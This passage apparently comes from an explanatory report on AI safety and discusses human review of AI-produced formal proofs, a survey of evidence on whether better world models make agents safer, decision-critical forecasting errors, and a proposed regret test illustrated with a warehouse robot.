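In the revised plan, legibility matters mainly for the specifications and assumptions, which people would concentrate on. AI systems would produce the proofs, which would be far too large for people to read. The tools should help people by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Ammann lists how much AI can help people with this work as an open question, because the answer still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

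### Better forecasts and safer behaviour

If people rely on a world model for safety, they need evidence that a better model leads to safer behaviour. Wang and colleagues survey 163 works available up to September 2026 and distinguish evidence about the model's predictions, the plans the agent makes with them, what the agent then does, and how the system performs over time, including after updates. Good results at one stage do not guarantee good results at the next.

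For example, one study in the survey found that more accurate next-step prediction does not always come with better control. Others found that penalising uncertain predictions, or including safety costs in imagined experience, improved results on particular tasks. Many studies evaluate only the model or the plan, and fewer trace an error through to an action and its consequences. Wang and colleagues found no evaluation that measured the whole chain, from the accuracy of the internal state and the ranking of actions to physical harm and timely intervention.

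The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plans are acceptable. Suppose the model forecasts a 10% risk for a route whose real risk is 20%. The warehouse's 1% rule rejects the route either way, so the error doesn't affect the decision. But if the model forecasts 0.9% for a route whose real risk is 1.1%, the rule accepts a route it should block, even though the error is much smaller. The average error over all forecasts wouldn't show which errors are decision-critical.

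They propose a more direct test, which no one has yet established as a standard. Researchers would take a fixed set of plans and score each one both in the agent's world model and in an independent simulator or test site. They would then calculate

$$\text{regret} = U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^{*}) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat{\tau})$$

where $\hat{\tau}$ is the plan that looks best in the world model, $\tau^{*}$ is the plan that is best according to the independent reference, and $U_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score. Take the robot with $w$ = 2,000, without the 1% rule, in the warehouse with the forklift. Its world model prefers the long route, which really scores −50 − 2,000 × 0.05 = −150. The short route scores −60, so the regret is 90 seconds of delay. The test reveals this only if the simulator's designers knew about the forklift, or if the robot drives the real route often enough to meet it.
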